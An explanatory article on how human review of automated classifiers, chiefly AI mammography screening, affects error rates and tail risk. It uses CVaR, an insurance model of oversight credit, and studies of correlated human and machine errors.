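# Human Review of Automated Classifiers and the Tail Risk That Remains

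## Classifiers, reviewers and tail losses

In human review of automated classifiers, a person checks the category that software has assigned to a case and changes it if necessary. Hospitals use it for scans, banks for loan applications and fraud alerts, and public agencies for benefit claims. A *classifier* here is any system that sorts cases into categories, whether it runs on machine learning or on fixed rules, and the *reviewer* is the person who can change its output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. They judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn that it can also add errors.

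### A mammogram, a score and a radiologist

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at twelve sites could also use a commercial AI system as part of a study known as PRAIM. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

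The software gives each examination a *score* from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). A *threshold* is the score above which a classifier flags a case, and this system has two. It tags examinations below the lower threshold, about 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It applies a "safety net" to those above the higher threshold, roughly the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these images unaided. If she calls them unsuspicious, the software shows an alert marking the suspect region, which she accepts or rejects.

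A *false positive* is a flag on a healthy woman, and a *false negative* is a cancer that the classifier labels as normal. An *override* is a decision by the radiologist that differs from the software's output. It is correct if it fixes an error and wrong if it creates one.

Radiologists used the system for 260,739 women, and the alert appeared on 2,233 examinations. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. It is unknown how many rejections were correct, because women whose alerts are dismissed usually have no further tests. Eisemann and colleagues left the question to a follow-up two to three years later.

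Radiologists also overrode normal tags. Of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal, 8,032 still went to a consensus conference and 1,905 led to a recall. Often only one of the two radiologists was using the AI viewer, so some of these disagreements came from a reader who never saw the tag. If each recall counts as an override, 20 were correct because the woman had cancer, and 1,885 were wrong.

The *catch rate* is the share of the software's missed cancers that the radiologists caught. The numerator is 20, but the denominator is unknown because it includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Those cancers are part of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the safeguard is applied. Some are later found as interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues,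 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

### Fewer errors can cost more

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The Norwegian study *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used an AI system to score 122,969 past examinations from 1 to 10, then estimated what would have happened if radiologists had read only those with higher scores. Sending examinations with scores of 6 and up to double reading would have given a recall rate of 2.6% and a cancer detection rate of 0.60%. Sending only those with a score of 10 would have lowered the rates to 1.2% and 0.53%.

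Per 10,000 women, the stricter cut-off therefore avoids about 133 false alarms but misses about 7 more cancers. It makes far fewer errors, but it is the worse choice unless a missed cancer costs less than about 19 times as much as a false alarm. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) cites American malpractice payments of close to $1 million per litigated failure to diagnose breast cancer, against about $1,200 of follow-up care for a false positive. Most missed cancers presumably never reach a court, but one lawsuit for every forty or so would make the stricter cut-off more expensive, even without counting harm to the patient.

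A threshold can also become wrong after it is set. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system moved from stored images to a live trial at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, its scores shifted enough that the threshold had to be recalibrated.

### Which errors the reviewer gets to see

Organisations place the reviewer in one of four positions, and the position limits which errors the reviewer could possibly correct, however skilled they are.

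**Review of every case** is the most expensive arrangement, and it puts both kinds of error in front of a person. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot et al., 2024) describes a Spanish programme in which radiologists read all 11,998 examinations with the AI's marks on display. The software rated 7,917 examinations as low risk. One of the 108 detected cancers was among them, and a radiologist still read that examination. Reviewers can still miss things in the cases they read, though. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those with no tag. Part of the gap must be that easy images take less time, but a cancer tagged as normal also gets the shorter reading.

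Under **review of flagged cases only**, the reviewer can clear false positives but never sees false negatives. Fraud teams that work through a queue of alerts review this way. The Spanish trial *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), which covered 31,301 women, used the same approach in one arm. Examinations that the AI rated low risk were counted as normal without being read, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, detected cancers rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose by 14.8%. The trial team also ran ordinary double reading of the same women in parallel, so they could find cancers in the examinations that the AI arm left unread. A service that adopted the scheme to save labour would presumably drop the parallel reading, and with it the only prompt way to find those missed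 cancers.

A third arrangement is **review of the cases the classifier is unsure about**, in which the classifier abstains and passes those cases to an expert. The idea goes back to a rejection rule by Chow, which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes as the origin of the field. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed this for mammography under the name "decision referral". The reviewer sees both false positives and false negatives if the classifier was unsure about them, but doesn't see the errors it made confidently.

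In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model answered 1,218 test prompts and got 89 of them (7.31%) wrong. Accepting the most confident 80% of its answers unchecked would let 25 of those errors through. A reviewer who checked the other 243 answers without making a mistake would catch the remaining 64 errors, or 72% of the total, and no amount of reviewer training could raise that figure. This is true even though the model's confidence is informative (its 427 most confident answers contained no errors). The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists the belief that systems will hand over atypical cases as one of the flawed assumptions about oversight, since a system may have no mechanism for doing so even when it registers high uncertainty.

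The last form of review is **appeal after the decision**, where the reviewer sees only contested cases. Someone wrongly refused a loan has a reason to complain, but someone wrongly approved does not, and a woman given a false all-clear does not know there is anything to appeal. The reviewer therefore misses errors that seem to favour the applicant, as well as errors against people who lack the time or knowledge to object. The decision has also already taken effect, which is why the European Union's bulletin treats oversight before that point as the most consequential kind.

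### Expected loss, value-at-risk and CVaR

An error rate counts all errors equally, however much each one costs. Suppose two screening systems, A and B, each process ten groups of 2,000 women and make ten errors in every group, so both have an error rate of 0.5%. Suppose also that a missed cancer costs $1 million and a false alarm costs $1,000. These costs are rounded from the figures above and assume that every missed cancer leads to a claim. The table lists the groups from smallest to largest loss, in thousands of dollars.

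| Group | A: missed cancers | A: loss | B: missed cancers | B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,009 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,009 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,009 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,009 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 1 | 1,009 | 1 | 1,009 |
| 8 | 1 | 1,009 | 1 | 1,009 |
| 9 | 2 | 2,008 | 2 | 2,008 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,008 | 6 | 6,004 |
| **Expected loss** | | **1,009** | | **1,009** |
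| **Value-at-risk, 80%** | | **1,009** | | **1,009** |
| **CVaR, 80%** | | **2,008** | | **4,006** |

*Expected loss* is the plain average: add the ten losses and divide by ten. *Value-at-risk* at the 80% level is the smallest loss that at least 80% of outcomes do not exceed, here the eighth in order. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 20% of outcomes, here the last two. (Risk managers more often use 95% or 99%, which ten losses are too few to show.)

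Systems A and B have the same error rate, expected loss and value-at-risk, but B's CVaR is twice A's. Value-at-risk marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point are. This is the main reason to prefer CVaR for measuring *tail risk*, the exposure to the rare outcomes with the largest losses. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki use CVaR this way, and in their mammography case study the most accurate threshold has up to four times the tail risk of the threshold with the lowest CVaR.

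One technicality matters for short tables like this. A common definition of CVaR, which the computing notebook *stochastic risk measures* gives, is the average of all losses at or above value-at-risk. In the table that would take in every loss of 1,009 as well, and the answers would be 1,259 for A and 2,508 for B. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), showed that the usual definitions agree when losses vary continuously and can come apart when they jump. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the properties of CVaR for the jumpy case. Their formula takes the minimum, over all values of η, of

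η + E[max(X − η, 0)] / (1 − α),

where X is the loss, E its average and α the level. For system B the minimum falls at η = 1,009 and comes to 4,006, the average of the worst two.

If a reviewer added to system B catches four of its ten missed cancers, the expected loss falls from 1,009 to 609, whichever four they are. CVaR falls by a quarter, to 3,007, if the four are the scattered ones in groups 7 to 9, and by half, to 2,006, if they all come from group 10. The catch rate is 40% in both cases, so a risk model needs more than the catch rate to estimate how review changed the tail. The effect of review depends largely on why six misses fell in one group. If the cause was a faulty scanner or an unfamiliar kind of tumour, the radiologist might miss those cancers too. This would be a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes many cases or several safeguards fail together.

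### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* says human-factors researchers first described it in aviation. It can affect even people who already have the right answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiology residents who had classified a mammogram correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

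The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, an undue distrust of the machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, while aversion raises the *wrong-override rate*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. According to the literature summary in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), both occur, depending on context, and aversion is often stronger among experts. This is a problem because organisations tend to appoint experts as reviewers.

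### Why the kind of evidence matters

To quantify the effect of human review, we need to estimate three things: the change in the error rate, counting both the errors reviewers catch and the correct decisions they wrongly override; the change in tail losses; and the *oversight credit*, which is the reduction in risk that a risk model should attribute to review.

Most studies provide evidence about the error rate rather than tail losses, largely because even large samples contain few rare errors. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) estimates that 10,000 screening examinations contain about 50 cancers at typical European rates. The classifier misses some of these, and the reviewer catches some of those misses. Even the results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,915 women, were consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers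 with AI support to 18% more, based on figures in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). Missed cancers are also common compared with the losses that worry an insurer or a bank. If an error occurred once in 100,000 cases, a service the size of PRAIM's AI group would see two or three. If its reviewers caught three out of three, their true catch rate could still be as low as 37%, because reviewers with that rate would catch all three one time in twenty.

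Researchers have ways around this, but each has drawbacks. A mathematical model can calculate CVaR to the dollar, but only from assumed catch rates. Experimenters can add errors to the cases under review, but this changes how people read them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists found 61% of the cancers in ordinary screening and 81% when the same examinations appeared in a cancer-rich reader study. Randomised trials in live services avoid that distortion but run into the small numbers described above. Only two of the 13 mammography studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled were prospective, and the rest were mostly simulations on old data. Observational studies can be larger, but reviewers' own choices can affect which cases end up in which group. Some PRAIM radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched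 to other software for the rest, which forced Eisemann and colleagues to change their analysis plan. Case reports of disasters describe the tail directly but have no denominator. Safety standards and bank rules record the credit that institutions have agreed to give human review, which is evidence about practice but only indirect evidence about reviewers.

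## The insurance model that credits review with lower tail risk

*Algorithmic Insurance*, the paper by Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, puts a dollar value on human review. In their model, a firm that operates a classifier buys liability insurance against the harm its errors cause. The premium rises with the CVaR of those losses, so the firm saves money by lowering it. It can do this by moving the threshold or by paying people to check the output. (The figures below come from the paper's current version. Earlier versions have different ones.)

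### Setting the threshold for bad outcomes

The model starts from a set of scenarios, each of which is one way the classifier's errors and their costs could turn out. In each scenario, the loss at threshold t is

loss(t) = (false positives at t × cost of each) + (false negatives at t × cost of each).

Each threshold therefore has its own distribution of losses across the scenarios, and its own CVaR. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki pick the threshold with the lowest CVaR.

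The threshold that maximises accuracy is usually different. Flagging the scans whose scores lie right at the threshold adds one error for every healthy woman among them and removes one for every woman with cancer. If cancer becomes more likely as the score rises, accuracy is therefore highest when half of these borderline scans show cancer. Cancer is so rare in screening that few scans look that suspicious, and a classifier set this way would leave many cancers unflagged.

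The best threshold changes when errors have different costs. Suppose a false positive costs $1,200 and one missed cancer in twenty leads to a $1 million claim, so a miss costs $50,000 on average. The threshold with the lowest expected loss flags every scan with more than a 2.3% chance of cancer, which is 1,200 / (1,200 + 50,000). Under the accuracy rule, a scan with a 10% chance would pass as normal, although leaving it unflagged costs an average of $5,000, compared with $1,080 for flagging it.

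Minimising CVaR means striking the same balance using only the worst scenarios. If claims are more frequent or larger in those, and a miss costs $100,000 on average, the cut-off falls further, to 1.2%. (If false positives were what made the bad scenarios bad, it would move the other way.)

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove that the extra tail risk from a wrong threshold grows with the square of its distance from the best one. CVaR is almost flat near its minimum, so a slightly wrong threshold adds little risk, but doubling the distance roughly quadruples the added risk.

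Their case study applies this to mammography, both for screening women without symptoms and for diagnostic imaging of women with a lump or another reason for concern. Moving from the accuracy-maximising threshold to the CVaR-minimising one cut tail risk by 44% in screening and 75% in diagnostic imaging, before the firm paid for any review.

### The oversight formula

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki then add human review with a single multiplier:

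residual CVaR = CVaR × (1 − ξ · g(ζ)).

The amount of oversight is ζ (zeta), which ranges from 0 to 1. In the general model, ζ stands for how interpretable the classifier is, presumably because people correct more errors when they can follow the reasoning behind an output. In the mammography case study, it is the share of cases that a person reviews. The formula uses one variable for both, although a hospital can spend money on each separately. A hospital that reviews a third of its scans with good explanations may catch more errors than one that reviews half of them with none.

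The *benefit curve* g converts the amount of oversight into a share of the maximum benefit. It rises from 0 with no review to 1 with full review. The case study uses g = ζ^1.5, so reviewing half the cases gives about 35% of the maximum.

The last term, ξ (xi), sets that maximum. It is the algorithm's CVaR divided by the human's. A value of 0.5 means that a person working alone would have twice the algorithm's tail risk, and it caps the reduction from review at 50%. A human with higher tail risk has a lower ξ, so their review gets less credit.

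### How much review the firm would buy

The firm weighs the premium it saves against the cost of the reviewers. Let C be the CVaR without review, λ the premium per dollar of CVaR, and K the cost of reviewing every case. The cost in the case study is cubic, so reviewing a share ζ costs Kζ³. The firm's net saving is then

λCξζ^1.5 − Kζ³.

More review pays for as long as the next small increase in ζ saves more premium than it costs. The two are equal when

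1.5λCξζ^0.5 = 3Kζ²,

which gives an optimum of

ζ* = (λCξ / 2K)^(2/3).

If this exceeds 1, the firm should review everything. Otherwise, the best share to review rises with the size of the exposure and the reviewer's ability, and falls as review gets more expensive. The table shows the calculation for the case study, with ξ = 0.5 and CVaR in millions of dollars.

| | Screening | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
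| CVaR without review | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Optimal share of cases reviewed | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Benefit curve g at that share | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Residual CVaR at the optimum | 19.9 | 8.4 |
| Residual CVaR with full review | 11.0 | 5.0 |

The optimum is far below full review. With these curves, the firm spends half of its premium saving on reviewers and keeps the other half. The optima imply that reviewing every case would cost about 2.6 times the premium it saved in screening, and 1.6 times in diagnostic imaging. The diagnostic service reviews a larger share of its cases, despite its smaller exposure, because review costs less there relative to the premium it saves.

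By the paper's own numbers, correcting the threshold reduces tail risk much more than review does. Optimal review removes 9% of the tail risk in screening and 16% in diagnostic imaging, while correcting the threshold removes 44% and 75%. In diagnostic imaging, even full review removes less than correcting the threshold.

This calculation includes only the premium, but a policy with a deductible or a cap leaves some losses with the firm. An appendix to the paper considers a firm that also counts these retained losses. Review reduces both the premium and the retained losses, so this firm has reason to buy more of it. If review reduced both by the same amount, for example, the optimum under the formula above would be 0.52 in screening and 0.73 in diagnostic imaging, with a residual CVaR of $17.8 million and $6.9 million respectively.

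In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) model insurance for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing code or databases on their own. Insurance by itself only moves a loss from the firm to the insurer, while a control such as human review can prevent it. A fully insured firm that considers only its own costs will pay for review only if the insurer can observe the review and lowers the premium for it.

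### What ξ can and cannot measure

The formula gives strange results as the human reviewer gets better. This table shows the screening results under full review for different values of ξ, in millions of dollars.

| ξ | CVaR of the human alone | Residual CVaR with full review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 44.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | −22.0 |

At ξ = 1, the human and the machine have the same tail risk, but the formula gives a tail risk of zero when the human checks the machine's work. This can't be right, since a radiologist who misses cancers when she reads alone will presumably miss some when she checks the software. If she is better than the software, which is a common reason to employ a reviewer, the formula gives a negative residual risk, which is impossible. It gives plausible answers only for reviewers who are much worse than the machine.

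A weaker human reviewer can still reduce the risk, because two imperfect readers can each catch what the other misses. How much the risk falls depends on whether they miss the same cases. Two radiologists with identical CVaRs might miss the same ten cancers or ten different ones, and the ratio of their CVaRs is 1 either way. To know what a reviewer contributes, we would have to measure her catch rate on the software's errors, which later sections discuss.

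Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assumed that ξ is 0.5 and did not measure it. A higher ξ makes each review more effective and also leads the firm to buy more reviews, so the reduction in CVaR at the optimum grows with the square of ξ. In screening, optimal review lowers CVaR by $2.1 million at ξ = 0.5. With the costs unchanged, the reduction would be $0.5 million at ξ = 0.25 and $8.3 million at ξ = 1, a range too wide to be of much use to an insurer setting a discount.

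### Which cases the reviewer sees

The benefit curve is also an assumption, and an odd one. With g = ζ^1.5, the first tenth of cases reviewed delivers 3% of the maximum benefit and the last tenth delivers 15%. If the hospital picked cases at random, each tenth should deliver about the same benefit on average. If it picked the riskiest cases first, the first tenth would deliver the most. It is hard to think of a sensible way to choose cases that would leave the most valuable ones for last.

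*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) decides case by case instead. The setting is software that reads fields, such as amounts, from financial documents. Let q be the probability that the software read a field correctly, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the probability that the field is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the field costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review pays if and only if

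q < 1 − r − c/L.

The value of reviewing a case depends on the stakes as well as the software's confidence. Suppose a case has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and review would halve that chance. If an error costs $1 million, the review is worth up to $500. If an error costs $1,200, it is worth up to 60 cents. A hospital that chose cases for review by confidence alone would treat these two the same.

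Choosing cases by expected loss can reduce the amount of review needed to reach a given level of tail risk. Xu and colleagues compared policies on 1,000 records of AI coding agents at work, and a policy that sent 18.8% of tasks to review had the same CVaR as one that reviewed 51.3%. The curve in *Algorithmic Insurance* would give the second policy about 4.5 times as much credit as the first.

This is good evidence that the share of cases reviewed is a poor measure of protection, but it is little evidence about reviewers. No claims history exists yet for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues used fixed rules to assign a dollar loss to each task, then multiplied that loss by an assumed effectiveness to get the loss avoided. Their headline result, a 72% fall in CVaR from well-targeted controls, depends on the assumed effectiveness much as the mammography results depend on ξ.

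The document-recognition rule also allows for review doing harm, which the oversight formula does not. If the software gets 0.1% of fields wrong and 0.2% are wrong after a person has checked them, the firm would do better to skip the review even if it were free. In the oversight formula, ξ and g are never negative, so more review can never raise the CVaR. The formula therefore omits wrong overrides, which do occur in mammography. At $1,200 each, the 1,885 wrong recalls in the PRAIM study would cost about $2.3 million.

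### The 131 missed cancers

In the screening case study, the classifier at its operating point produces about 7,700 false positives and 131 missed cancers a year. A reviewer who sees only the flagged scans sees more than 98% of these errors, and could greatly reduce the error rate without finding any of the missed cancers.

Suppose again that a false positive costs $1,200 and that one missed cancer in twenty leads to a $1 million claim, a rate chosen to put the total close to the case study's $22.0 million. False positives then cost $9.2 million, and chance variation in their number moves that figure by only about $0.1 million a year. Claims account for the extra loss in a bad year. They average 6.6 a year, but if they arise independently of each other, the worst 5% of years have 12.3 on average.

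Now add a reviewer, with costs in millions of dollars and claims averaged over the worst 5% of years:

| Reviewer | Errors left | False-positive cost | Cost of claims | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,831 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 21.5 |
| Clears half the false positives | 3,981 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.9 |
| Catches half the missed cancers | 7,766 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 16.8 |
| Does both | 3,916 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 12.2 |

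The second and third rows have almost the same CVaR, for different reasons. The reviewer in the second row checks flagged scans, which lowers the routine cost of false positives, a part of the loss even in bad years. She doesn't reduce malpractice claims, so a policy that covered only malpractice would pay out the same amount in the worst years with or without her. The reviewer in the third row fixes only 65 or 66 errors, fewer than 1% of the total, and lowers the loss entirely by reducing claims.

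The third row also contradicts the assumption that losses of every size shrink by the same percentage. This reviewer halves the average number of claims, but the claims cost in the worst years falls by only 39%. Chance variation shrinks more slowly than the average, which puts an unlucky year further above the average in relative terms. So even in this easy case, where errors are independent and the reviewer catches each one with the same probability, a 50% catch rate doesn't justify a 50% credit on the tail. If the software and the reviewer both misread unusual tumours, the credit should be smaller still.

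The problem gets worse for an insurer that covers many hospitals using the same software. Independent claims average out across a large portfolio, but claims from a faulty update that reaches every hospital at once do not. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches q(1 − q)D², where q is the probability of the shared failure and D is the amount by which it raises the average claim. With q = 1% and D = $10 million, the standard deviation stays at about $1 million per policy however many hospitals join. Review reduces this shared risk only if reviewers catch the errors the update causes. Applying a uniform percentage assumes that they catch those errors as well as any others.

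Reviewing only flagged cases has limits in other fields too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the main American food assistance programme. In the standard set-up, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, so reviewing flags alone fixes 64% of detectable errors. If either rate falls to 60% while the other stays at 80%, the share fixed drops to 48%, and 17 jurisdictions reach the error target. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raises that count to 25 when the AI flags fewer errors and to 24 when reviewers correct fewer.

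A reviewer of flagged scans could still reduce missed cancers indirectly if the hospital lowered the threshold once she was in place. The oversight formula excludes this effect because it holds the threshold fixed. Suppose she clears three quarters of the false positives at $50 a scan. Flagging a healthy woman then costs $350 on average instead of $1,200, so it makes sense to flag more scans. If a missed cancer costs $50,000, the best cut-off falls from a 2.3% chance of cancer to 0.7%, and the software catches some of the 131 cancers it used to miss. This only works if she rarely clears a real cancer. If she wrongly clears one in five, the best cut-off is about 0.9%, and she misses a fifth of the cancers the software flags.

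## How machine errors, reviewer misses and wrong overrides combine

Suppose a reviewer checks every case, and there are only two categories, so that changing a wrong output always makes it right. Let e be the share of cases the classifier gets wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate and w her wrong-override rate. A final decision can be wrong because she missed one of the classifier's errors, which happens in a share e(1 − c) of cases, or because she overrode a correct output, which happens in a share (1 − e)w. The error rate after review is therefore

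e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

Review lowers the error rate if she fixes more errors than she creates, that is, if ec is larger than (1 − e)w. The break-even wrong-override rate is

w = ec / (1 − e).

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors corrects 1.2% of all cases when the classifier gets 2% wrong, and 0.12% when it gets 0.2% wrong. The better classifier gives her fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct outputs to wrongly override. If she wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs, she cuts a 2% error rate to 1.3% but raises a 0.2% error rate to almost 0.6%. At these catch and override rates, she adds more errors than she removes once the classifier's error rate falls below about 0.8%.

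That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Let M be the average cost of the errors she catches, W the average cost of a wrong override and k the cost of checking one case. Review now pays if ecM > (1 − e)wW + k, and the break-even rate becomes

w = (ecM − k) / ((1 − e)W).

If each error a reviewer catches would have done ten times as much harm as each error she introduces, and checking takes almost no time or money, then review reduces total harm as long as she makes fewer than about ten wrong overrides for every error she catches.

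If we leave out k, overrides reduce the cost of errors when the share of them that are correct exceeds W / (M + W), an equivalent test that needs neither e nor c. With equal costs, that share is half. At $50,000 for a missed cancer and $1,200 for a false alarm, it is 2.3%, the same as the best cut-off for flagging a scan. Of the 1,905 recalls after a normal tag in the PRAIM study, 20 were correct, or about 1%. Those recalls would break even if a missed cancer cost about $113,000. The true cost could be that high, since the $50,000 covers only malpractice claims. The test is easy to apply because hospitals follow up the women they recall, but it doesn't measure how many cancers radiologists missed by accepting a normal tag.

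### Hard cases are hard for both

The c in the formula is the catch rate on the classifier's own errors, which an organisation may not have measured. It may know only what share of cancers the software misses and what share a radiologist misses when reading alone. Multiplying these two rates gives the share that both would miss only if the cancers the software misses are no harder for the radiologist than any others. In that case, if the software misses 10% and the radiologist 20%, both would miss 2%.

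Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. They had hoped that independently written versions of a program would also fail independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already proposed that this happens because some inputs are harder for everyone.

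Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this idea to mammography. Their subject was an early kind of software that marks suspicious regions for a reader to look at. If the software and the reader examine a film separately, the probability that both overlook a cancer is

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance.

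The covariance measures whether the cancers that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the reader. It can be positive even if the software and the reader don't influence each other.

Data from Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, show how large this term can be. They re-analysed a study in which 50 readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without the software. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the software. The table uses their figures for the 44 readers who were less able to tell cancers from healthy cases.

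| | 45 easy cancers | 15 difficult cancers | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 18% | 73% | 32% |
| Unaided readers miss | 10% | 71% | 25% |
| Both miss, if independent within each group | 1.8% | 52% | 14.3% |

Multiplying the two overall rates would give 8.0%, a little over half of the 14.3%. Put another way, these readers would catch 75% of cancers in general but only about 55% of the ones the software missed. The readers' rates differ between the groups by construction, because their own misses define difficulty, but the software's rates do not. The sample is small, though, and the original investigators chose it to include plenty of hard cases. (The paper's tables also disagree about whether the software correctly marked 41 or 45 of the cancers.)

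Human and machine errors remain correlated with newer AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared crowd workers with language models on 3,957 items, with tasks such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three workers was right on 62.5% of items and the Sonnet model on 65.3%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of items, but both were wrong on 22%.

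A second model would be a worse checker than a person in this respect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that because people and machines learn differently, they should share fewer errors than two machines do, and the measurements so far support this. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four models on 999 images. The correlation in which images they got right was 0.26 to 0.34 between a human and a model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. Shi and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 0.41 for a human and a model and 0.60 for two models.

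Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals test a model on their own cases before adopting it. Clinicians would record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, and the hospital would count how often both were wrong. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians err on 9.5%, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%, compared with the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. They suggest rejecting a model if this overlap might exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, but the test requires a very large sample. At these error rates, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass in only 3% of 1,000-case audits, and even with 20,000 cases it would pass only 60% of the time. A hospital without that many cases would have to assume some dependence, as nuclear safety analysts do when they assign a dependence level to successive human actions.

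### How seeing the output changes the rates

All of these figures describe people who worked without seeing the machine's answer. Reviewers usually do see it, which can make their errors more like the machine's. Shi and colleagues also had workers answer with help from Sonnet, which offered up to three candidate answers with reasons. If the workers' answer is the final one, their results translate directly into the terms of the formula:

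| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (right when the model was wrong) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Wrong-override rate (wrong when the model was right) | 23.7% | 16.4% |
| Error rate | 37.5% | 38.3% |

The error rate barely changed because the workers corrected fewer of the model's errors but also overturned fewer of its correct answers. With a second kind of help, based on the Gemini model, accuracy rose by two points while the catch rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would have shown an improvement. Shi and colleagues compare conditions and don't claim that the help caused these differences. The trade-off is bad for tail risk if the model's uncaught errors are the most harmful ones. With Sonnet's help, the workers' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on detailed unsafe plans but rose on safe plans.

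In the mammography study, the software's effect depended on who was using it. With the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The original investigators had reported no significant effect overall. Povyakalo and colleagues chose where to divide the groups after looking at the data, and six readers is very few, so the result suggests that an average can hide opposite effects but is not a reliable estimate of their size. It still matters to a hospital that assigns its hardest cases to its best readers, because the software could lead them to miss more cancers.

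Improving the software also has limits. Strigini and colleagues give an example with made-up but realistic numbers, in which 90% of cancers are easy and readers using the software miss 18.9% overall. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on easy cancers lowers the overall miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers without a prompt. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Perfect software would still leave 16.6%, since readers sometimes dismiss a cancer even when the software has marked it. These figures assume that readers don't become less attentive as the software improves.

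### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer who has seen the machine's output must decide how much weight to give it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this decision. A worker must sort a case into one of two equally likely categories. The worker and the AI each receive some of the separate cues that make up the evidence, and the *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker has also seen. Each adds up their cues into a score, which is positive for one category and negative for the other. The worker then multiplies the AI's score by her *trust* β and adds the result to her own score. A β of 1 counts the AI's score in full, and a β of 0.5 halves it.

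The model centres on *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating the AI's score as entirely new evidence. A worker who does this double-counts the cues she shares with the AI. For example, if a radiologist and the software both react to the same bright spot, she takes their agreement as confirmation, although it rests on a single observation.

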